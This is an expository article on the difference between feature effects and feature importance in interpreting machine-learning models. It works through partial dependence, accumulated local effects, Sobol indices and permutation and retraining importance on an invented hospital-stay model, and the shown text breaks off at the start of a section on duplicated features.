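# Feature effect and feature importance: how the purpose of an explanation decides which of the two a number is read as

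## Models, features and two questions about them

A predictive model uses known facts about a case, called features, to estimate something not yet known. For example, it might use a patient's age and diagnosis to estimate how many days the patient will spend in hospital. People who rely on such a model often want to understand it one feature at a time, and they can do this in two ways. A *feature effect* is the change in the model's prediction when a feature changes. A *feature importance* is a score for how much a feature matters to the model, which people use to compare or rank features. Parr, Wilson and Hamrick (2020), in *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance*, write that practitioners routinely confuse the two and have probably made business and medical decisions based on that mistake.

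### A model of hospital stays

The facts that go into a model are its features, and the number that comes out is its prediction. Take an invented model with three features. C records whether a patient has a certain rare complication (1 for yes, 0 for no), A is the patient's age in years, and N is a code in the patient's file that has no bearing on health at all. The model predicts the stay in days as

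f = 2 + 10C + 0.2A + N

so a 50-year-old without the complication and with a code of 0 gets a prediction of 12 days, and a 70-year-old with the complication and a code of −1 gets 2 + 10 + 14 − 1 = 25.

| Feature | Meaning | Distribution among patients | Range shown | Part of the true expected stay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | rare complication | 1 for one patient in 100, otherwise 0 | 0 and 1 | yes |
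| A | age in years | roughly normal, mean 50, standard deviation 20 | 10 to 90 | yes |
| N | meaningless code | roughly normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | −2 to 2 | no |

The range shown is the range of values that a chart of the model would cover. For age and the code, it extends two standard deviations either side of the mean, which includes about 95% of patients.

A feature distribution is how often each value of a feature occurs in the population considered, and the model's formula does not determine it. If a children's hospital ran the same model, the prediction for any given patient would be the same, but the average prediction (12.1 days with the distributions above) would differ. This matters in the bulldozer auction data that Parr and colleagues use. The price keeps falling as a machine ages, which is useful to know about old machines too, but most of the machines on which anyone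 would check a model are new. The researchers therefore weight their importance score by how common each year of manufacture is, and leave their score for "impact" (roughly their word for effect) unweighted.

The three features are also independent, so knowing a patient's age does not help predict the complication or the code, as it might with real patients. Suppose instead that a tenth of 70-year-olds had the complication and no 30-year-olds did. Changing only the age in one patient's record from 30 to 70 would still raise the prediction by 8 days, but the average predictions for 70-year-olds and 30-year-olds would differ by 9 days, because some of the older patients also have the complication. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) tests how much this choice of comparison matters on real data. It ranks features once by changing each of them freely and once by changing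 it only to values found in similar cases. The two rankings agreed fairly well on an insurance data set (Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.80–0.82) and much less on Californian house prices (0.47–0.58). Because the features in the hospital model are independent, any disagreement between effect and importance there cannot be due to correlated features.

### True outcomes and loss

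The true outcome is the patient's actual length of stay. A loss measures how far a prediction is from the true outcome, often as the squared difference. If the 70-year-old above goes home after 28 days instead of the predicted 25, the squared loss is 9. Training a model means giving an algorithm past cases with their true outcomes and having it search a family of formulas for one with a small average loss. People care about the expected loss on new cases from the same population, and the average loss on past cases is only a stand-in for it. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) call this expected loss the generalization error in *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis*.

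N is in the model because of overfitting. Among the patients in the training data, higher codes happened to go with longer stays, and the algorithm fitted this coincidence along with the real patterns. The true expected stay is 2 + 10C + 0.2A, which does not include N. On new patients, the code only adds random error to the predictions. With squared loss, including it raises the model's expected loss by exactly the variance of N, which is 1.

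This also happens in real software. *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)*, a worked example in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, describes a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) whose features include two columns of random values. When importance is computed from the training data, both columns receive some, and the random numerical column ranks among the most important features.

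### Probing a fitted model

You can read a formula with three terms directly, but a random forest or a neural network has no formula short enough to read. Anyone who can run such a model can still probe it by changing the inputs and seeing how the predictions change. Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues (2019), in *Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation*, break a range of such methods into the four steps of their title. With the hospital model, this could mean drawing 1,000 patient records, adding ten years to every age, running the altered records through the model and averaging the changes in prediction, which gives 2 days.

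The same four steps can also produce importance scores. If we shuffle the ages among the 1,000 patients, run the model again, and aggregate losses instead of predictions (which requires the true outcomes), we get a permutation importance. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) expresses it as a ratio, which equals 2 if shuffling the feature doubles the model's loss. The shared steps are probably one reason people confuse feature effect with feature importance.

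Either way, probing yields facts about the fitted model, which may or may not be facts about patients. Raising the code by 1 always raises the predicted stay by a day, but not the actual stay. Models of the same data can also differ from one another. Parr and colleagues trained four kinds of model on a well-known set of Boston house prices and ranked the features of each with SHAP, a method that splits every prediction among the features. The rankings differed noticeably. The random forest and the boosted trees agreed on the top two features, but a support vector machine put those two in the reverse order. They conclude that one should compute a feature's impact directly from the data, without a model. That makes sense if the question is about houses, but if it is about the models, there is no reason to expect their rankings to match.

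### The two questions

Someone with a fitted model can ask how its prediction changes if a feature changes, and how much that feature matters compared with the others. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) define both ideas in *Marginal effects for non-linear prediction functions*. A feature effect is "the direction and magnitude of a change in predicted outcome" that results from a change in feature values. Importance is "an indication of a feature's relevance to the model". They add that the two "are related", since one can also consider a feature important if it has a large effect on the prediction.

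"Related" is a weak word, and I think calling it well chosen would overstate how much it settles, since they next point out that relevance can be measured in more than one way.

One can measure a feature's importance by shuffling its values and seeing how much worse the model performs, or by calculating how much of the variation in the model's output comes from the terms that contain the feature. Only the first method needs true outcomes, so the two need not agree with each other, let alone with the feature's effect.

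The definition of effect leaves fairly little open. One still has to choose the size of the change and the patients to make it for, and marginal effects and partial dependence curves are different ways of choosing. But the answer will be a number of days with a sign, such as 2 days added for ten more years of age. Importance scores mostly have no sign. *φ-Table* (2025) treats size and direction as different statistical objects. If stays were long for infants and the very old but short in between, age would matter a great deal to the model, yet there would be no good answer to whether age lengthens or shortens the stay.

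Authors disagree about what importance means. In the *Methods Overview* chapter of his book on interpretable machine learning, Christoph Molnar writes that each method defines importance differently. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) reports a consensus that importance should at least be related to a feature's predictive power, but the consensus seems narrower than the paper suggests. In *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, Främling (2023) starts from decision theory and defines importance as how much changing a feature's value can change the model's output, compared with other features. That definition does not depend on whether the output is correct, so the code N has some importance under it but none under a definition that requires predictive power.

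Terminology varies between papers. Främling uses "influence" only for amounts measured against a baseline, and distinguishes it from importance. *AICO* (2025) defines a "feature effect" as how much masking the feature changes a model's predictive performance on a single case, which counts as importance under the 2024 definitions. Readers who see "effect" in a paper therefore have to check whether it refers to a change in the prediction or in the loss.

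### Which feature is the biggest?

The coefficients in the hospital model are 10 for the complication, 0.2 for age and 1 for the code. The complication's larger coefficient does not settle whether it matters more than age, because the 10 compares a patient who has the complication with one who does not, while the 0.2 compares two patients one year apart in age. Fifty years of age add as much to the prediction as the complication does, so age makes less difference than the complication between a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old, but more between a 20-year-old and an 85-year-old. The formula does not determine which pair of ages to compare.

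Which feature is biggest also depends on whose prediction it is. The complication adds 10 days for one patient in 100 and nothing for the other 99. A doctor treating that one patient and a manager planning beds for the whole hospital could both sensibly ask which feature is biggest, but they would need different comparisons.

Even when it is clear which feature matters more, it may not be clear how much more. Parr and colleagues give the example y = x₁² + x₂ + 100, with both features spread evenly between 0 and 3. Feature x₁ changes y twice as much as x₂ does when contributions are measured from zero, and about three times as much when they are measured from each feature's average contribution.

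It is not even clear whether the code N matters at all. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) define what it means for a feature not to matter before asking how much it matters. They give several definitions. Under the functional one, a feature is irrelevant if the prediction function does not depend on it anywhere. N is relevant by this definition, since f changes by a day for every unit of the code. Under the risk-based one, a feature is irrelevant if the best achievable expected loss is the same without it. N is irrelevant by this definition, because the true expected stay does not depend on the code. They say explicitly that they are not looking for a universally correct definition, and it is hard to see what such a definition could say about N, since both verdicts are true.

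These problems arise even in a simple model where independent features add up. They get worse when features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives a case with three variables, where the outcome depends on an interaction between Z and W, and Q is only correlated with Z. Taken alone, none of the three has any importance. Given the other two, W scores 1, Z scores less than 1 because Q can partly replace it, and Q scores 0. A Shapley score, which averages what a variable adds over all the orders in which the variables can be revealed, can still give Q some credit, because Q helps when W is known and Z is not. Interactions can also produce conflicting rankings when the variables are independent.

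In sensitivity analysis, an older field that studies how a model's outputs depend on its inputs, practitioners choose a setting, which defines what importance means, before they compute anything. Scholbeck and colleagues give two common settings, which are finding the inputs that matter most and finding those that matter so little that they can be held fixed. For the hospital model, the question "which feature is biggest?" has to be made equally definite. It could mean how many days a specified change in each feature adds to a specified patient's prediction, how much of the spread in predictions across all patients comes from each feature, or how much worse the predictions for new patients become without that feature.

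## What a feature effect is

Being ten years older adds 2 days to the predicted stay of a 50-year-old without the complication, if the rest of the record stays the same. That sentence states a feature effect in full: a direction (the stay gets longer), a size in the units of the outcome (2 days), a starting point (this patient, at 50), a size of change (ten years) and an assumption that the other features don't change. People often leave out the last three. This does little harm in the hospital model, because a year of age adds 0.2 days for every patient at every age, but in a model with curves, jumps or interactions, the size of the effect means little without them.

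### Slopes and steps

Write x for the feature of interest, r for the rest of a patient's record, and f(x, r) for the prediction. In their paper on marginal effects, Scholbeck and colleagues compare two ways of measuring an effect. The first is the derivative, which is the slope of the prediction function at the patient's own value:

limit of [f(x + h, r) − f(x, r)] / h as h shrinks to zero

The second is the forward difference, which they call a forward marginal effect. You choose a step h, take it, and see how far the prediction moves:

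f(x + h, r) − f(x, r)

Most work on marginal effects uses the derivative. For a straight line, the slope times the step size is the change in prediction. Scholbeck and colleagues object to using derivatives for non-linear functions. Computing a derivative requires no step size, but interpreting it does, and people usually read it as the effect of increasing the feature by one unit. This reading assumes that the function follows its tangent for the whole unit, which a non-linear function may not do.

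Suppose the hospital model had a curved age term, 0.002A² instead of 0.2A. The slope at age 50 would still be 0.2 days per year, so thirty more years would seem to add 6 days, but the prediction rises by 0.002 × (80² − 50²) = 7.8 days. The error can be much larger. One of the functions in their simulations is 5 sin(2x) for positive x. Its slope at x = 0.5 is about 5.4, so a step of 2 would seem to add 10.8, but the function falls by 9.0 over that step.

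Decision trees are the other problem case. A tree sorts cases into groups and predicts one constant for each group, so the slope of its prediction function is zero nearly everywhere. If a tree predicted 8 days for patients under 65 and 14 days for everyone else, the derivative for a 60-year-old would be zero, but a step of ten years would add 6 days to the prediction. Scholbeck and colleagues illustrate this in an earlier version of the paper with a tree fitted to a quadratic curve. At x = −2.5 the derivative is zero, but a step of 1 crosses a jump in the prediction. The same is true of random forests and boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many trees.

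This seems right for anyone interested in a change of a specific size. Derivatives are still useful when only very small changes to a case matter, and researchers use gradients to explain single predictions of neural networks.

Steps have a cost of their own, which is that the two endpoints reveal nothing about the path between them. If ten years add 6 days, it is tempting to conclude that five years add 3. With the tree above, five more years add either 6 days or none, depending on the patient's age. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore suggest reporting a non-linearity measure next to each step. It compares the prediction function along the step with the straight line between the endpoints:

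1 − (squared distance from the line) / (squared distance from the mean prediction)

with both distances added up over the whole step. The measure is 1 if the function is exactly straight, and negative if a flat line at the mean would fit better than the sloping one. For the curved age term between 50 and 80 it is 0.98, so dividing the 7.8 days in proportion would not be far off. For the tree between 60 and 70 it is 0.67. They treat 0.9 as the threshold for "approximately linear" in their own examples, and concede that the threshold is debatable.

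### How big a step?

Scholbeck and colleagues say that the size of the step used to measure an effect should depend on the question and on the feature's units. For body weight, a kilogram is a more natural step than a gram, but a change of one kilogram may have little effect on health, so a doctor giving advice might prefer 5 kilograms. When a feature has no natural unit, they mention one standard deviation as an option.

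In the hospital model, all of the following are correct:

| Change | Effect on the predicted stay |
|---|---|
| Complication, from no to yes | +10 days |
| Age, one more year | +0.2 days |
| Age, 20 more years (one standard deviation) | +4 days |
| Age, from 30 to 80 | +10 days |
| Age, from 10 to 90 | +16 days |
| Code, one more unit | +1 day |
| Code, from −2 to 2 | +4 days |

When each feature changes by one unit, the complication has the largest effect, followed by the code and then age. When each changes over the range that a chart would show, age has the largest effect and the code the smallest. Both orderings come from the same model and differ only because the steps differ in size.

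The standard deviation is not a neutral choice of unit. The complication has a standard deviation of about 0.1, and no patient can have a tenth of a complication. Using the standard deviation also makes the effect depend on the feature's distribution, so a hospital with a narrower spread of ages would report a smaller effect of age from the same formula.

The data also limit how large a step can sensibly be. If we add fifty years to a 70-year-old patient's age, the formula still gives a prediction for a 120-year-old. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest on a quadratic curve between −5 and 5. Steps of 1 that start above 4 end outside the training data, and the effects there look nothing like the effects elsewhere. The researchers recommend shortening such steps or dropping the cases.

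### From one patient to many

Each effect so far has been for one patient. There are several ways to get from these individual effects to a statement about the whole model, and they differ in what they hold fixed and what they average over.

An individual conditional expectation curve (ICE curve) shows how the prediction for a single patient changes with one feature, without averaging over other patients. To plot it for age, you replace the age in the patient's record with each whole number from 10 to 90, keep everything else at its actual value, and plot the predictions. For a patient without the complication and with a code of 0, the curve is 2 + 0.2a, where a is the age you put in. For a patient with the complication and a code of −1, it is 11 + 0.2a. A forward difference is the vertical distance between two points on such a curve.

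Partial dependence is the average of these curves over all n patients:

PD(a) = (1/n) × sum over patients i of f(a, rᵢ)

To compute partial dependence on age, you set every patient's age to 30 and average the predictions, then set every age to 31, and so on. The rest of each patient's record stays the same, so the average covers the complications and codes that occur in the population. In the hospital model, the average at age a is 2.1 + 0.2a days, which is 8.1 days at age 30 and 18.1 days at age 80. Partial dependence on the complication has only two points, 12 days without it and 22 days with it.

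The average marginal effect also uses all patients, but leaves each of them at their own age and moves them from there:

AME(h) = (1/n) × sum over patients i of [f(xᵢ + h, rᵢ) − f(xᵢ, rᵢ)]

Making every patient ten years older adds 2 days to the prediction on average, and the partial dependence curve also rises by 2 days over any ten years. Scholbeck and colleagues prove that the two agree when the prediction function is linear in the feature, but they may differ otherwise. With the curved age term, ten more years would add 2.2 days on average, whereas the partial dependence curve would rise by 1.4 days between 30 and 40 and by 3.0 days between 70 and 80. The average marginal effect combines these different changes into one number, weighted by the number of patients at each age.

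The starting points matter even more for a yes-or-no feature. Under Scholbeck and colleagues' definition, switching to a category has zero effect for anyone already in it. If we give every patient the complication, the average prediction rises by 9.9 days rather than 10, because one patient in 100 already had it. If we take it away from everyone, the average falls by only 0.1 days. Both numbers come from the same coefficient of 10, and a manager who wants to know how eliminating the complication would change the predictions should look at the second.

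Another method is to average the patients' features first and then take the step. Statisticians call the result the marginal effect at means, and it describes an imaginary patient with the average value of every feature. In this hospital, that patient is 50 years old and has 0.01 complications. Because no real patient can have a fraction of a complication, Scholbeck and colleagues consider such averages sensible only for continuous features.

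### When features go together

Partial dependence sets every patient's age to each value in turn, including ages that make no sense with the rest of their record. In the earlier variant of the hospital, where no 30-year-old has the complication, computing the curve at age 30 requires predictions for 30-year-olds who do have it, and the training data contains none. A formula that adds up its terms can still give reasonable predictions there, but a flexible model may predict almost anything. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning* (Apley, 2016) describes this as a serious pitfall of partial dependence and proposes accumulated local effects as an alternative.

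The method works as follows:

1. Cut the range of ages into intervals, say of five years.
2. For each patient in an interval, predict once with the age at the lower end and once with the age at the upper end, leaving the rest of the record alone, and take the difference.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the youngest interval to the age of interest.
5. Shift the finished curve up or down so that its average over the patients is zero.

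No patient's age is changed by more than five years, so the records stay close to real ones. The average includes only patients near the age in question, whereas partial dependence averages over all patients.

Comparing the average predictions for real 70-year-olds and real 30-year-olds would also avoid unrealistic records, but it gives the 9-day difference from before, one day of which is due to the complication. Accumulated local effects give 8 days because each difference compares a patient with the same patient at a slightly different age, so the complication does not change.

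Accumulated local effects and partial dependence measure different quantities. When features are correlated and interact, the two curves differ even for a perfectly known function. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) uses the test function x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂, in which both features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Going from x₁ = 0 to x₁ = 1 raises the partial dependence curve by 1, because x₂ is 0 on average and the interaction cancels. It raises the accumulated local effects curve by 1.45, because cases with a higher x₁ mostly have a higher x₂ too, and the same step in x₁ raises the function more when x₂ is higher.

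Which of these curves is the effect of x₁ depends on the assumption about the other features. Partial dependence fits a question about changing x₁ across the whole population while each case keeps its own x₂. The other curve fits a question about small changes in x₁ among cases as they occur. Long stretches of that curve need some care, because a rise between ages 30 and 80, for example, adds up small changes for different patients, none of whom covers the whole range.

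### Effects that cancel out

An average effect near zero can mean that a feature has no effect, or that its opposite effects on different cases cancel out. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) constructs an example of the second. The outcome is 3x₁ + x₃ when x₃ is above zero and −3x₁ + x₃ otherwise, plus some noise, and the features are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. Moving x₁ from −1 to 1 raises the outcome by 6 for half of the cases and lowers it by 6 for the other half. A small neural network trained on 500 cases accounted for 94% of the variance in new data, yet its partial dependence curve for x₁ was nearly flat, so a reader who saw only that curve would conclude that x₁ is useless.

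The individual curves show the problem, since half of them go up and half go down, but they don't show which other feature is responsible. Herbinger and colleagues' method, GADGET, searches for that feature by looking for subgroups in which the individual curves agree.

It starts by shifting every curve so that its own average is zero. Otherwise, the age curves of two hospital patients would count as different just because one patient has the complication and a curve that lies 10 days higher, even though age has the same effect on both. It then sums the squared distances between the individual curves and the average curve over a grid of feature values. It tries splitting the cases in two at every cut-off of every feature, and keeps the split that leaves the smallest total distance within the two groups. It can then repeat the search within each group.

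In the example, GADGET split the cases at x₃ = −0.003, almost exactly where the true relationship changes direction. The split removed 98.6% of the variation among the curves for x₁ and left one group with a slope close to 3 and another with a slope close to −3. These regional effects describe the cases in their groups well, whereas the global curve described almost none of the cases well.

Real data produce the same pattern. For bike rentals, Herbinger and colleagues show that the hour of the day affects predicted demand differently on working days than on other days, and the global curve blends the two effects. Scholbeck and colleagues apply a related method to 4,898 Portuguese white wines, using a model that predicts tasters' ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. Raising the pH by 0.3 changes the predicted rating by about 0 on average, but it adds 0.12 for wines low in alcohol and subtracts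 0.39 for wines high in alcohol. These changes are small on a ten-point scale, but the division by alcohol content was the same in all 500 random subsamples.

How many times to split is a matter of judgement. Herbinger and colleagues prove that if the algorithm may split on every feature that interacts with the ones of interest, enough splits will remove the disagreement entirely. But that can take many groups, and forty regional curves may help a reader no more than forty individual curves would.

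The search can also find meaningless divisions. In another simulation, only x₁ and x₂ interact, x₃ is nearly a copy of x₂, and x₄ is irrelevant. GADGET nevertheless split on x₃ in every setting, and sometimes on x₄. The safeguard is to shuffle the outcomes, retrain the model, and repeat this many times to see how much disagreement arises by chance. When the search was limited to features that clearly exceeded this level, the splits on x₃ and x₄ disappeared.

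Correlated features are a problem here too. When the correlation between x₁ and x₃ in the first example was 0.7 or lower, the kind of curve GADGET used made little difference. At 0.9, with a neural network, GADGET split first on the right feature in only 70% of 30 repetitions when it used partial dependence, compared with 100% when it used accumulated local effects. This supports Apley's warning, but it also suggests that the problem is modest until the correlation is very strong.

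### How accurate the curves are

An effect curve for a real model is an estimate, and it can be wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with the choice of curve. Heiß and colleagues compare estimated curves with the curves of the true function, and divide the expected squared error into the squared bias and the variance, each with a part that comes from the model and a part that comes from the estimation:

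- Model bias arises if the learning algorithm systematically misses the true shape.
- Model variance arises because a different training sample would have produced a different model. The effect of the code N in the hospital model is an error of this kind, since in another sample the coincidence might have run the other way.
- Estimation bias arises if the computation is off on average even for a fixed model, for example because the intervals in accumulated local effects are too coarse or contain no cases.
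- Estimation variance arises because the averages run over a limited number of cases.

They show mathematically that the estimation variance of partial dependence falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of cases. For accumulated local effects with K intervals, it falls roughly in proportion to K/n, because each average uses only the cases in one interval. In both methods, once the partial dependence curves are centred, this variance depends on interactions. If a feature doesn't interact with any other, all of its individual curves have the same shape, so it hardly matters which ones are averaged. In the hospital model, two patients would be enough to get the centred age curve exactly right.

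Practitioners disagree about whether to compute these curves on the larger training set or on data the model has not seen. To compare these options, Heiß and colleagues simulated data from three known functions, with 1,250 or 10,000 cases each. They fitted boosted trees and a generalized additive model (a sum of smooth curves, here with pairwise interactions), once with well-tuned settings and once with settings chosen to overfit. They computed the curves on the training data, on a held-out fifth of the data, and by cross-validation, which means fitting five models on four fifths of the data each, computing each model's curve on the remaining fifth, and averaging the five curves. They repeated everything 30 times.

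Using the training data introduced no noticeable bias, even for models that overfitted. The number of cases mattered much more, especially for accumulated local effects. For an interacting feature and overfitted boosted trees with 1,250 cases, the variance of the accumulated local effects curve was 1.02 on the training data, 4.66 on the held-back fifth and 0.66 with cross-validation. The held-back variance is unsurprisingly high, since 250 cases spread over about 100 intervals leave two or three in each. The corresponding values for partial dependence were 0.09, 0.11 and 0.05.

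When features are correlated, however, accumulated local effects can be more accurate than partial dependence. For the function with a correlation of 0.9, and well-tuned boosted trees trained on 1,250 cases, the average squared error for x₁ was 0.28 for partial dependence and 0.016 for accumulated local effects. With the well-tuned additive model, the error of partial dependence was 0.005. Extrapolation probably explains the difference between the models. The additive model could represent the product x₁x₂ and extend it into regions without data, but the trees could not. More data reduces the variance of accumulated local effects, but it does little to improve a partial dependence curve that relies on feature combinations that almost never occur.

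Heiß and colleagues conclude that computing effect curves on training data is safe in practice and often preferable, and that cross-validation is a good alternative if the model may be overfitting. They tested only two kinds of model and a handful of features, so their conclusion may not hold for large neural networks. It also doesn't extend to importance. They note that permutation importance, which depends on the model's errors, can differ between training data and new data. Their conclusion may therefore not apply to importance scores computed from effect curves, as in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025).

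The code N illustrates the difference. Its effect curve rises by one day per unit on both the training patients and new patients, because the curve depends only on predictions and the model is the same. Computing the curve on different data would therefore never reveal that the effect is a coincidence. Refitting the model could, if the new training data lacked the coincidence, but cross-validation would probably help only in part, since any two of its five training sets share three quarters of their patients.

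## What feature importance is

In the hospital model, the effect of the code N is one day per unit, for every patient and on any data. Its importance is 1, 2, 0 or −1, depending on which common method one uses, and none of these numbers is a mistake. Each method removes the information in a feature and measures the resulting change, either in the predictions or in the loss. To remove the information, some methods shuffle the feature's values among patients, some draw plausible new values, and others train a new model without the feature.

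### Shares of the variance

The hospital model predicts 8 days for some patients and 25 for others. Variance-based importance is the share of this variation that is due to a feature. To compute it, you split the prediction function into a sum of parts:

f(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Here f₀ is the average prediction, f₁ is what x₁ adds to that average on its own, and f₁₂ is the joint effect of x₁ and x₂ that their separate parts leave out. Further parts cover larger groups of features. Statisticians call this split the functional analysis of variance. Scholbeck and colleagues trace it to a 1948 paper and complain that machine learning researchers later redeveloped it as partial dependence without knowing its origin.

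The hospital model needs only four parts, which are 12.1, 10(C − 0.01), 0.2(A − 50) and N. When features are independent, the parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the predictions:

- Age contributes 0.2² × 20² = 16.
- The code contributes 1² × 1² = 1.
- The complication contributes 10² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99.

Dividing a feature's contribution by the total, 17.99, gives its Sobol index:

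S = Var(f₁) / Var(f)

The index is 89% for age, 5.6% for the code and 5.5% for the complication. The complication comes last, although it adds ten days, because only 1 patient in 100 has it. The calculation doesn't use the patients' actual stays.

The Sobol index counts only what a feature does on its own. In Herbinger and colleagues' example, the Sobol index of x₁ is zero because its opposite effects cancel out. The total index also counts a feature's interactions with other features. In the same example, it is 90% for x₁ and 100% for x₃. These add up to more than 100% because the interaction between the two features is counted in full for both.

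There is a way to compute the total index without splitting the function at all. As before, write r for the rest of a patient's record, and let x′ be the feature value of another patient, picked at random. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the formula (here before dividing by the total variance):

τ = ½ × average of [f(x′, r) − f(x, r)]²

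You replace the patient's value with another patient's, square the change in the prediction, average over many patients and halve the result. You halve it because the difference between two random patients' values has twice the variance of a single patient's value. For age in the hospital model, the average squared change is 0.2² × 800 = 32, and half of that is 16 again. The change in brackets is the forward difference from the discussion of effects, with a random step instead of a chosen one, and squaring and averaging it turns it from an effect into an importance.

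### Shuffling a feature

Permutation importance starts with the same replacement but looks at the loss. Leo Breiman introduced it for random forests in 2001, and it now works for any model. With y for the true outcome and L for the loss, it is the average loss after shuffling the feature minus the average loss before:

PI = average of L(y, f(x′, r)) − average of L(y, f(x, r))

We can work this out exactly for the hospital model with squared loss. A new patient's actual stay is 2 + 10C + 0.2A + e, where e is the part that no feature can predict. Call its variance σ². The model's error is then e − N, and its expected squared loss is σ² + 1. If we give the patient someone else's age A′, the error becomes

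e − N + 0.2(A − A′)

These three terms are independent and average zero, so the expected loss rises by the variance of the last one, which is 0.2² × 2 × Var(A) = 32. The same steps give 2β²Var(X) for any feature with coefficient β that affects the stay as the model assumes. For the complication, this is 2 × 10² × 0.0099 = 1.98. Counting gives the same result, because shuffling changes the recorded complication for 1.98% of patients on average, and each of those predictions moves by 10 days, which adds 100 to its expected squared loss.

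For the code, 2β²Var(X) is 2, but the permutation importance is 0 because replacing N with another patient's code N′ changes the error from e − N to e − N′, which has the same variance. Shuffling increases the error only if the original values made the predictions more accurate, and the code was already noise.

| Feature | Effect of one unit | Variance contribution | Permutation importance, new patients |
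|---|---|---|---|
| Complication | 10 days | 0.99 | 1.98 |
| Code | 1 day | 1 | 0 |
| Age | 0.2 days | 16 | 32 |

The features are in a different order in each of the three columns. The order is complication, code, age by effect per unit; age, code, complication by variance contribution; and age, complication, code by permutation importance. The last two columns are in squared days, which is one reason people rarely quote them with units.

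The zero also depends on using new patients. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* derives a formula for linear models that reduces to 2β × Cov(Y, X) when the features are independent, where Cov(Y, X) is the covariance of the outcome and the feature. The code covaries with the length of stay among the training patients but not among new ones. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove that in a linear model fitted by least squares, a feature's permutation importance on the training data is always 2β² times its variance (they write it as a sum over cases). If the hospital fitted its model that way, the code would score about 2 on the training patients and rank above the complication.

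This seems a good reason to compute permutation importance on data that the model has not seen. But *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* proves that, for a sufficiently restricted class of models and with enough cases, the importance computed on the training data will be close to the true value for every model in the class. That doesn't contradict the hospital example, since a coincidence as strong as the one behind the code would be very unlikely in a large sample. The guarantee may be of little use, though, when the model is flexible and the sample is modest.

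The score can also be negative. If the model had learned that higher codes go with longer stays, but new patients with higher codes had shorter ones, shuffling the codes would improve its predictions. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* notes that when this happens, there is usually a better model that doesn't use the feature.

Some authors divide the two losses instead of subtracting them. Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl (2018), in *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models*, point out that a ratio may be easier to compare between models but becomes unstable when the original loss is close to zero. For age in the hospital model, the ratio is 1 + 32/(σ² + 1), where σ² is the variance of the unpredictable part of the stay. The ratio is 9 if σ² is 3 and about 1.3 if σ² is 99, although the model uses age in the same way in both cases.

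### A different hospital, and no plus or minus

Each of these scores depends on the feature's variance, so it changes with the population even if the model stays the same. Suppose the ages of patients at the children's hospital from earlier have a standard deviation of 4 years instead of 20, while the complication and the code are distributed as before. The variance contribution of age falls from 16 to 0.2² × 4² = 0.64, which puts it in last place. Its permutation importance falls from 32 to 1.28, below the complication's. The effect of being a year older is still 0.2 days. A ranking of features by importance therefore depends on both the model and the population, and a hospital that buys the model from another one shouldn't assume that the seller's ranking will hold for its own patients.

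None of the scores shows whether a feature lengthens or shortens the stay. If the complication shortened stays by ten days and its coefficient were −10, its variance contribution would still be 0.99 and its permutation importance on new patients would still be 1.98. The calculations square the change in prediction or compare losses, and both remove the sign of the effect. A negative permutation importance means that the model predicts better when the feature's values are shuffled, not that the feature shortens the stay.

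### Information that other features share

Permutation importance shows how badly a fitted model does when it gets wrong values for a feature. Someone deciding whether to stop recording that feature would want to know something else, namely how well a model could do without it. To find out, you train a second model on the remaining features and compare the losses:

RI = average of L(y, g(r)) − average of L(y, f(x, r))

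where g is the model trained without the feature. Statisticians often call this leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO.

If the hospital retrains the model without age, the new model predicts as though every patient were 50, and the loss rises by Var(0.2A) = 16, half the permutation importance. Shuffling raises the loss twice as much because the old model still uses the ages it gets, which now belong to other people, whereas the retrained model doesn't use age at all. Retraining gives an importance of 0.99 for the complication and −1 for the code. The loss falls without the code because the retrained model no longer adds a meaningless number to each prediction. The −1 is more informative than the code's permutation importance of 0, since it shows that the hospital would be better off dropping the code.

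*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* objects that this score compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much either one relies on the feature. It proposes the name "algorithm reliance", since the same algorithm trained both models. The objection is fair if the question is about a model already in use. For example, a regulator who wants to know whether a bank's credit model relies on postcodes learns little from a second model that the bank never used.

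Conditional permutation importance keeps the original model and the formula for permutation importance, but takes the replacement value x′ only from patients who resemble this one in every other feature. The score now measures what the feature adds to the rest of the record. When features are independent, the rest of the record carries no information about the feature, so ordinary and conditional permutation agree.

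Now suppose that age isn't independent of the other features. The hospital also has an estimate of each patient's age from a blood test, which the model doesn't use, and age and the estimate are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9. Among patients with the same estimate, the variance of age is 19% of 400, or 76. The ordinary permutation importance of age is still 32, but the conditional one is 2 × 0.2² × 76 ≈ 6.1. Retraining without age raises the loss by about 3.0, because the new model can use the blood test instead.

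Hooker and Mentch prove a general version of this for linear models. When the features are linearly related, dropping one and retraining raises the squared error by about β² times the part of that feature's variance that the other features can't account for, and conditional permutation raises it by twice as much. In their simulations with random forests and neural networks, conditional permutation and several forms of retraining also ranked the features in much the same order, and all of them gave two features less importance when the two became correlated. Hooker and Mentch call this the compensation effect. A feature can therefore score low either because it has little to do with the outcome or because something else in the data can replace it.

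### Age and year of birth

The extreme case is an exact duplicate. Suppose the hospital's data also includes each patient's year of birth B, which for simplicity always equals 2026 minus the patient's age. The model is unchanged and does not use B.

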